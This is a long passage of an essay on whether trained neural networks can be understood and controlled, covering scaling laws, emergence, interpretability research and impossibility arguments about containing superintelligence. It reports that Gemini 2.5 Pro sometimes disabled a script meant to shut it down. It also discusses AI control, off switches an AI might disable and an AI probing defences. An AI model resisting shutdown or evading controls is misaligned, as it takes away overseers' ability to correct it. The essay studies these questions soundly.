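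*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on records of other networks' progress to predict how networks will improve, rather than looking for one formula that fits every task. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts of accuracy were off by 1.99 per cent on average, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve. The method also worked on families of models that it hadn't trained on. People can therefore forecast many abilities quite well, and one of the better methods uses another network whose weights nobody wrote by hand.

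### Is a scaling law what Loosemore was looking for?

None of this directly refutes the global-local disconnect. Loosemore said nobody could derive a mind's overall behaviour from its mechanisms, and a scaling law isn't such a derivation. Researchers find one by training a series of models, measuring them and drawing a curve through the results, which is close to the method he recommended.

The law is still more useful to engineers than his argument would suggest. He had warned that a design might work while it was small and stop working as it grew, but OpenAI learned a lot about a huge model from tiny ones. Its engineers had partly created this regularity themselves. Repeatedly adjusting a run as large as GPT-4's was impractical, so they developed training methods that would behave predictably at every size.

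Researchers have also begun to derive scaling laws instead of only measuring them. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how loss falls with the amount of training text. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Tokens that are further apart in a text tell a reader less about each other. Suppose the connection between tokens *n* places apart weakens as *n*^−β.
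2. In a sample of *P* tokens, chance patterns hide any connection weaker than about 1/√*P*. A model can therefore learn connections only up to a distance of about *P*^(1/2β).
3. More context makes the next token easier to predict. Suppose the remaining uncertainty above the floor shrinks as *n*^−γ.
4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives a loss that falls as *P*^−γ/(2β).

For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is about 0.27 and β is about 0.94, so the exponent should be about 0.14. This matches the measured losses, even though the calculation uses only statistics of the text. With this exponent, using ten times as much text cuts the loss above the floor by about 28 per cent.

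This does account for one aspect of a network's overall behaviour, but it starts from the data rather than the network's parts. Researchers also disagree about whether the power laws reflect patterns in the data or something the networks have in common. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that networks trained to predict random walks, in which each step is partly random, follow power laws nearly as neatly as networks trained on language. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reviews this dispute and allows that each explanation may hold under different conditions.

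The disconnect is therefore narrower than Loosemore thought for average loss. But most people want to know what a mind can do, and a curve that gives a model's loss to two decimal places doesn't show whether the model will be able to forge a signature.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that larger language models had many abilities that smaller ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They called these abilities "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026)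 mentions word unscrambling and answering questions in Persian as other examples.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way researchers marked the answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many tests give credit only for an answer that is exactly right, while the probability a model gives to each correct token improves smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right. Its chance of getting them all right is that number to the tenth power:

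| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a bigger model raises accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.95, its score on the test rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Someone who had tracked accuracy per token could have predicted the jump, though it would surprise anyone who had looked only at whole answers.

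Schaeffer and colleagues were right that some of the mystery came from how answers were scored, but all-or-nothing scoring isn't arbitrary. A bank transfer with nine of ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account. If a task is useful or dangerous only when a model gets every step right, the jump matters in practice even though the underlying improvement is gradual. Deep Ganguli and colleagues had worried in 2022 that dangerous capabilities might appear this suddenly.

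*Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that a careful choice of measure reduces the irregular jumps but doesn't eliminate them. Some of the remaining irregularity is due to chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms, in a family of open models called Pythia, that two networks of the same size can have different abilities because they started from different random weights. When an ability appears during training is also partly random. For such abilities, even a perfect account of the effects of scale could give only the probability that a particular network has them.

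That paper also traces the jumps to attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens influence the current one. When its researchers patched a small number of heads, models showed abilities they hadn't yet acquired naturally. An ability may therefore be nearly complete and lack only one small part. Krakauer and colleagues similarly describe a computer program that doesn't work until someone adds the last loop, a sudden change that wouldn't puzzle a programmer.

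People can also bring out an ability without changing the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models suddenly got much better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step, and that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. The school was therefore partly right about particular abilities. Its members had a weaker case if they thought unpredictability was a permanent feature of minds, because researchers have already found ordinary causes for much of it.

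### Is this emergence, and is it intelligence?

Krakauer and colleagues, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute for complexity research, think that most of this debate misuses the word "emergence". In their view, a system has emergent properties when people can describe it in a new, much shorter way that still predicts what it will do. For example, engineers can work out how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and speed, without knowing where any molecule is. A surprise or a sudden jump isn't enough to show emergence, and emergence doesn't have to happen suddenly.

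Krakauer and colleagues define emergence as a short-cut that gives people "levers for control and design", which is almost the reverse of Bedau's weak emergence, where there is no short-cut. Someone who hears that a language model is emergent therefore can't tell whether this is good or bad news for its engineers without knowing which definition the speaker is using.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. A crystal is an example of knowledge-out emergence, since its elaborate structure comes from identical atoms interacting by simple rules. In knowledge-in emergence, a system such as a brain or a language model takes in a huge amount of structure from its surroundings, and learning adjusts its parts one by one. The order in a trained network might then be little more than a copy of the order in its data. In the extreme case, the network would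 have a separate mechanism for every regularity in the text and no simpler description.

Researchers can't tell these possibilities apart by test scores, so they have to look inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had shown it. This could be the kind of compact description that emergence requires. But another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues thought there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves.

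Krakauer and colleagues set a still higher standard for emergent intelligence, which they summed up as "less is more". A calculator is very capable, but it can't adapt its method for square roots to a new kind of problem. An intelligent person solves many problems with a few ideas, often by analogy, and with little effort. People can also reorganise what they know after hearing one sentence of instruction. The group concluded that language models showed emergent capability at best, and saw little reason to expect intelligence from them.

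Mathematical results from 2026 make that conclusion harder to defend. Claude's proof about invariant subspaces took five pages, and a large collection of calculators doesn't produce short proofs of things nobody knew. Krakauer and colleagues could answer that they judge intelligence by how efficiently a mind reaches its results, and that a model using vast computing power falls short of that standard. That position is consistent, but it means a machine could outdo mathematicians at mathematics for years without counting as intelligent.

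### Wolfram's wall of stones

Wolfram approached the subject through cellular automata, looking for the simplest systems that could still learn. In one experiment, each cell in a row has one of three colours, and a rule sets its next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 27 possible combinations, so the rule has 27 entries. Wolfram wanted a rule whose pattern, starting from a single coloured cell, would last exactly 40 steps and then die out. He started with a rule that did nothing and repeatedly changed one entry at random, undoing any change that took the lifetime further from 40, until he had a rule that worked.

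Different runs produced quite different rules, and Wolfram couldn't see a clear mechanism in any of them. The rules generated complicated patterns that happened to stop at the right time. He got similar results from grids in which each position could follow either of two rules. After 50,000 random changes, a more elaborate grid could compute a simple mathematical function, again with no mechanism he could identify.

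He concludes that training searches the huge variety of things that simple programs can do and keeps pieces of computation that happen to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism for the task. He thinks these pieces are typically irreducible. He compares the process to building a wall by fitting together whatever stones are lying around as well as possible, instead of making bricks that fit. The only explanation for the pattern in such a wall is which stones happened to be there.

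Wolfram's account is probably the best case anyone has made that deep learning supports the school. It explains how training can succeed without a theory, and why the trained network is so hard to understand. It is also consistent with scaling laws, because Wolfram thinks every irreducible system has "pockets" of regularity that people can describe simply, and he counts smooth training curves among them. He isn't sure that such curves reveal anything about how a network processes information.

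He goes further and argues that people have to choose between power and understanding, because a system whose behaviour they can know in advance must be reducible and so can't make full use of computation. But his own experiments give a reason to doubt that power always requires giving up so much understanding. In one, he searched for a grid whose pattern would last exactly 50 steps. He noticed that a person could easily make one by putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place. Random changes normally missed this solution and found a messy one, so the mess came from his search method rather than from the task.

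Language may not have such a tidy solution, and nobody has found one. Nor has anyone proved that the computation inside a large language model is irreducible, and Wolfram's grids of coloured cells are very different from a network that proves theorems. Wolfram allows for pockets of order, but it is not known how much of a trained network they cover, or whether they include the parts that people most need to understand.

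## Can a trained network be understood from its parts?

Researchers can look for Wolfram's pockets of order in a trained network. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out how the network's parts produce its answers. This is the most direct test so far of Loosemore's global-local disconnect. If a mind's behaviour can't be traced to its mechanisms, researchers shouldn't be able to predict the effect of changing one part of a capable network.

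### Neurons, features and circuits

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of neurons works on each token separately. A neuron computes a number, its activation. It multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in all.

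A feature is something the network represents, such as the fact that a text is in French. It may correspond to one neuron or to a pattern across many. A circuit is a small set of parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour.

Networks would be much easier to understand if each neuron stood for one feature. Researchers came to doubt that neurons work this way, partly because one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. With two neurons and three concepts, for example, concept A could turn on the first neuron, B the second, and C both. Neither neuron then stands for a single concept, but the pair still identifies the concept as long as A and B never occur together. If networks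 do this whenever they have more concepts than neurons, which concepts share a neuron is more or less arbitrary, and studying neurons one at a time reveals little.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls two discouraging results from 2023. In a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that re-describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a much longer list.

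### From Dallas to Austin

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to analysing individual neurons. They asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, but a model might have memorised the answer.

Arora and colleagues first estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's scores for its five most likely next tokens. If a neuron's activation is 2, and each unit of activation raises the scores by 0.3, the neuron contributes 0.6. But a transformer is nonlinear, so the 0.3 changes as activations change. To handle this, they fixed certain quantities at their values for this particular question, which turns the rest of the calculation into multiplication and addition. The result is an approximation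 for that question, not a general formula for the model's behaviour.

The method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 of them by hand whose automatically written descriptions looked especially meaningful, and sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The labels are loose. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is described only as "words ending in 'un'".

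To check the labels, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's new answer. Every group except "state" changed the model's first choice, in ways that fitted the five groups' labels. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states instead. They then varied a single "say a capital" neuron across 50 similar questions. In most of them, this could switch the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

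The model therefore does seem to use Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer Austin. The experiment is also one of the smaller tests of Loosemore's argument. Researchers changed particular mechanisms, and the effects on the whole model were mostly what they expected.

Arora and colleagues don't report how much of the Dallas answer their 23 neurons explain. They do report such a figure for a simpler task, in which the model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". Their measure is:

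faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term is the strength of the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. To measure the circuit, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average activation, and for the baseline they set all the neurons to their averages. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 in the baseline and 4.8 with only the circuit working normally, the faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness.

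The connections between neurons were harder to reduce to a small number. In a separate test on the same task, it took about 100,000 of them to get above 80 per cent. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. So a grammar rule that a small child can follow may depend on few parts of a network and still have no short explanation.

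### Are most neurons readable after all?

Cammarata reaches a much broader conclusion. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related functions. About 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

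Cammarata thinks that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence. InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also reconsidered a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They had presented this as superposition, with the car feature stored across the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination.

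Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to mix concepts began with one function and then took on related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent depends on what he counts as one function and how weak an activation he considers.

His colleagues at Goodfire studied another open model more formally: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many "expert" blocks of neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only this description, another model could distinguish passages where the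 neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activations. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain why neurons may have seemed harder to interpret than they are. Earlier researchers mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap studied what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper).

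They tested such interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many parts and still be interpretable.

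These findings are mostly about single neurons, but a prediction depends on a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group called inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for anyone to follow at once, even if each one is clear.

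Even if a network's parts are readable, the connections between them may not be. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even if every feature were correctly identified, the features would still have to share the limited space of the running total. Some would then have strong links that are useless or even harmful to the model, and someone who read only the weights could mistake these links for part of a mechanism. Turner and colleagues also still regard neurons as mixing several features, so the dispute over superposition is not settled.

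### The case for studying the whole first

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) had already argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that explaining AI from the bottom up was probably hopeless. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and isn't one of the AGI researchers discussed here, but he and Hiscott start from a premise those researchers share, that large networks are complex systems with countless weak nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up neurons.

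Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are too large to explain briefly. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and people want an explanation they can hold in their heads. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a big model. A summary would also leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

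The argument from size works against a complete explanation that is also short. It is weaker against explanations of one behaviour at a time, such as how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, and programmers work with partial explanations of large software every day. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a response to the Goodfire papers, notes that people took up this research partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A description of how a neuron behaves on ordinary text may not help much with that.

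Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". Besides Chinchilla, they cited a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. They also cited saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when layers of the network were randomized.

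Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommended "representation engineering", in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. They noted that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation matters more than any single component. Their view gives Loosemore little support, because they think people can still understand and engineer a network at a higher level, even if complexity prevents them from understanding it from its parts.

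Some interpretability researchers say the field's poor record comes from studying the wrong parts of the network. Earlier comparisons had used the combined output of a whole block. Arora and colleagues used each neuron's own activation instead and found circuits that were about 100 times smaller.

The other answer is to concede much of the argument. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explained why their team at Google DeepMind had abandoned the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately they reproduced a network's activity with few features. But the team couldn't tell from better scores whether they understood the network any better. They learned far more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that detectors built from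 sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

The team now picks a concrete task and tries the simplest method first. For example, DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Instead of examining the model's neurons, the researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

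Nanda and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", though they couldn't rule out that it would work with more time. Hendrycks commented that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter defended the search for deep understanding, arguing that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics before he worked it out.

DeepMind changed course before the neuron findings of 2026, and Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change after them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 18 months, and studying models at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than failure. Models increasingly solve problems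 without writing out their reasoning, so people need other ways to find out what they are doing.

The two approaches also help each other. In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a set of concepts that a model can report and use in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They found these concepts with a tool called the J-lens, which estimates the average effect of a change in one layer on the words the model later produces. This research is at the level Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended, but Shone and Dunlap then used the J-lens to read single neurons.

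### Explaining a mechanism and deriving one

Loosemore imagined a mind with a few "funky" mechanisms that it couldn't do without and that nobody could explain, even afterwards. The neuron studies haven't found any such mechanisms, but they don't rule them out. He thought 99 per cent of such a mind might be perfectly understandable, and Cammarata's estimate leaves 2 to 4 per cent unexplained. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest activations, which may not belong to the unexplained neurons. A better test would remove only the unexplained neurons and compare the damage with that from removing equally active neurons whose functions are known.

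Loosemore's main claim was that no designer could start from the behaviour they wanted and deduce the mechanisms that would produce it. Arora and colleagues worked in the other direction. They recorded the activity of a network that could already name state capitals and traced the answer back. Nobody could have deduced beforehand that a particular neuron in the 24th layer should push the model towards naming a capital, and in another training run different neurons might well do that job. Finding an intelligible mechanism in a trained network therefore does not refute Loosemore. People can likewise follow a glider cell by cell in the Game of Life, although the rules gave them no reason to expect one.

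They would refute him if they could use mechanisms found this way to write a capable network from scratch, as Conway used gliders to design a computer.

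## Can a system be controlled if its behaviour cannot be derived in advance?

Nobody can yet build a capable neural network from mechanisms they understand, so AI companies have to control systems whose behaviour they can't work out beforehand. Several researchers have argued that such control is impossible, and some offer proofs. Others have tried to change how trained models behave and measured the results.

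### Ashby's law

The oldest of these arguments comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety applies to a regulator meant to keep something steady despite disturbances. "Variety" means the number of distinguishable states. *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that a regulator that responds the same way to two different disturbances will get two different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

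Suppose a boat meets winds from eight directions, and its rudder has only two positions. One of the positions has to serve for at least four of the winds, and those four winds will push the boat onto four different courses. Even a perfect helmsman can't get the number of courses below four. If variety is in bits, so that each extra bit doubles the number of states, the law becomes a subtraction:

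V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here E is the outcomes, D is the disturbances, R is the regulator's responses, and K is buffering, meaning protection that works without any response. Eight winds are 3 bits and two rudder positions are 1 bit, so without buffering at least 2 bits remain, which means at least four possible courses. A heavy keel that halves the effect of the wind would add 1 bit of buffering and lower the minimum to two courses.

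The law seems to count against controlling a superhuman AI. If the AI can do far more things than its operators have responses for, they will be unable to control some of the outcomes.

But operators seldom need a single outcome. If the boat is crossing a wide bay, all four courses may be acceptable. The law sets a minimum number of outcomes but doesn't determine whether they are harmful. Operators can also increase their own variety with tools, such as software that examines every action an AI proposes.

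Ashby's law also assumes that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes, which isn't true of all control. Switching off a computer has the same result whatever program it was running. A proof checker can only accept or reject a proof, yet it blocks every invalid one and is far simpler than the mathematicians and AI models whose work it checks. Controllers that only stop a process or block its output therefore need much less variety than controllers that have to counteract each disturbance. An off switch still works only if the AI can't disable it and someone uses it in time, and the law doesn't settle whether a particular system meets those conditions.

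### Can a program detect every harmful program?

A more formal argument comes from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve at all. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine. Their proof builds on Turing's work on the halting problem:

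1. Suppose someone has a harm-checker that always correctly decides whether a given program, with a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and write a new program that runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if *T* stops and not otherwise.
4. The harm-checker could therefore decide whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the harm-checker can't exist.

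For example, *T* might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To decide whether the combined program is harmful, the checker would have to settle a question about prime numbers that mathematicians have studied since 1742.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The program that defeats the checker contains an explicit instruction to harm people, so an inspector could ban it without knowing anything about primes. More generally, a controller can refuse to run any program that it can't show to be safe. This blocks every harmful program, along with some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this option by defining a controller as something that must also allow every harmless program to run.

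Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", idealised computers that write as many symbols as possible for their size before stopping. No general method can identify the busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the best known machine with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and people believed but couldn't prove that about 40 others would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration worked out whether each remaining five-state machine stops, and proved that the best known machine was the best possible. So people can sometimes solve all the cases they care about even when a problem has no general solution.

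Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already prove the correctness of restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think this won't help with a superintelligence, because it would run on a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the whole world as input. They are probably right that nobody could verify everything such a system might do. But people routinely write simple, provably correct programs in the same languages, so using a powerful language doesn't make every program uncheckable. Designers can also choose a program they are able to check, or put the crucial limits in a small separate component, instead of trying to control an arbitrary program. Nobody has yet built a highly capable AI with a proof that it won't harm people, so these points show only that the theorem doesn't rule one out.

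The theorem also applies to people, not only to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, and they quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine too. The theorem would therefore rule out containing an accountant, yet banks keep accountants within limits fairly well by dividing their duties and auditing their work. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are right to feel safe for practical purposes. They doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't answer the question.

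The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI. The undecidability proofs support him if "fully" means guaranteed in every case. They don't rule out keeping a particular system within acceptable limits.

### Wolfram's dilemma

Even a carefully chosen program may be irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what it will do without running it. In his 2023 talk *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything*, Wolfram described the choice between powerful AIs and predictable ones as a dilemma for society. He told Katherine Mangu-Ward, in *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), that an AI restricted to predictable actions "can't do very much".

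Wolfram gave a practical example in an interview excerpted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*. He had considered letting ChatGPT run the code it wrote on his own computer, and realised that it might log into his accounts and send emails. He could forbid it to modify any file, but then it couldn't do many of the things he wanted.

Stephen Wolfram argues in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023) that testing doesn't make an AI fully predictable, because it might pass every test and still do something unexpected after an earthquake unlike any before it. He also thinks nobody could prove that an AI will never do anything "crazy", under any realistic definition of the word. He says the same is true of people in charge, but finds some comfort in the fact that they will suffer from their own mistakes.

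The dilemma is less severe if people want to predict only that an AI will stay within certain limits. Nobody can reliably predict a strong chess program's move in a new position without running it or another strong program, but a few lines of code that reject illegal moves can guarantee that the move will be legal. This doesn't weaken the program, because it can't win by making illegal moves. Power and predictability conflict when a limit rules out useful actions along with harmful ones, as Wolfram's ban on modifying files would. Preventing harm to people is harder, because no short piece of code can recognise it as easily as an illegal chess move. This would be true even if AIs were perfectly reducible.

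*Setting the Demons Loose*, a philosophy paper about Wolfram's concept of irreducibility, argues that an irreducible system isn't necessarily unpredictable. A commenter on the interview similarly argues that engineers and social scientists deal with countless variables but can still estimate which option is likely to turn out best.

By Wolfram's own account, the dilemma hardly applied to the ChatGPT of 2023. Data passed through its network only once for each token, so he considered its computation "quite shallow". It could do deeper computation by using its own output as input, but he thought it rarely did so in practice. Newer models that reason at length and run programs are closer to the systems he had in mind.

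Wolfram expects people to live with unpredictable AIs as they live with the weather, by arranging civilisation so that surprises don't fundamentally matter. This is a kind of control, because it limits the damage from events that nobody can prevent, as a sea wall does in a storm. But unlike a storm, a capable AI with a bad goal might search for weak points in the defences against it.

### Setting AIs against one another

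Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, including Hector Zenil, argue in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) that full alignment with human values is mathematically impossible. They think people should instead cultivate many AIs with different goals, so that no single one becomes dominant.

Part of their argument relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. They infer that a general AI will run into such statements and have to guess, which will make its behaviour unpredictable. But a machine can obey a limit without settling every truth of arithmetic. A lift does this when it keeps its doors shut between floors, and a much more capable machine could too.

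Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also imagine an AI agent that simulates an arbitrary program and gives steady answers only if that program stops. No general method can decide whether such an agent's answers will ever become steady. As in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, the agent is designed only to create this difficulty. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody can predict or steer AI behaviour at all, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that guardrails restricted the output of companies' models.

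They argue for diversity on the grounds that the probability of all the AIs turning harmful falls exponentially as the number of AIs grows, provided that their objectives are unrelated. If each of five AIs has an independent 10 per cent chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five will is 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one will is 41 per cent, so people are safe only if the others can stop it. The AIs' failures also may not be independent, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Loosemore's proposal had the same weakness, because its thousands of weak constraints might also fail together.

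The group tested its idea with debates about ethical questions, such as whether to allow euthanasia and how to stop the exploitation of nature. The published version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), reports ten debates in each of two set-ups, with 1,029 comments in all. In one set-up, proprietary models debated with a human who tried to provoke them. In the other, open models debated with each other, and two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to be subversive. Each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. The researchers tracked changes in the meaning, tone and complexity of each model's comments to detect shifts in its opinion.

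The open models' opinions shifted far more often than those of the proprietary models. Their comments formed more than 12 clusters of meaning, while the proprietary models' comments formed at most five. The group takes this as evidence that "managed misalignment" makes a population of AIs more resilient.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. It measured how much opinions varied, and no AI tried to cause damage or had to stop another from causing it. The two set-ups also differed in their provocateurs as well as their models, with a single human in one and two AIs in the other. The 2025 version acknowledges that the second provocateur probably caused the open models' greater variability. It also reports that two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the subversive ones. A diverse group may therefore spread a bad idea as well as resist it.

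### Control and creativity

Open-ended systems, which keep producing new things as evolution does, pose a different difficulty. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can control such a system's creativity productively and predictably. They consider searches that might invent new neural networks, new learning algorithms or even AGI. People run such searches to get things they haven't thought of, so they can't list beforehand everything the search should avoid.

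*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that open-ended AI trades control for creativity. Rules that worked at one stage may fail at a later one, so people have to keep revising them. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) extends this concern to any AGI, arguing that both the AGI and its environment are complex systems. Nobody could anticipate every situation the AGI will meet, and its values might change with experience. The paper concludes that people who aim for perfect alignment misunderstand what general intelligence is. It adds that an AGI would perceive and act so differently from people that the two would lack a common framework for agreeing on values, much as people and other animals lack one. Such a gap seems less likely now that the most general AI systems learn from human writing and can discuss human values fluently.

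Having to keep revising the rules is a burden, but it doesn't make control impossible. Charles Ofria had to change his safeguards twice before they stopped his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He could do this because he noticed each failure and could pause the simulation while he thought about it. Developers would have much less time to respond if their system was already running on other people's computers and changing quickly.

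### Steering a network by its results

AI companies already influence networks that they can't fully explain. After a language model learns to predict text, companies use preference training to make it more helpful and less harmful. The model writes two answers to a request, and a person or another model chooses the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers. If answers A and B have scores *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ, the predicted chance that people will prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a 2-point lead for A gives 88 per cent. An optimiser then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the choices.

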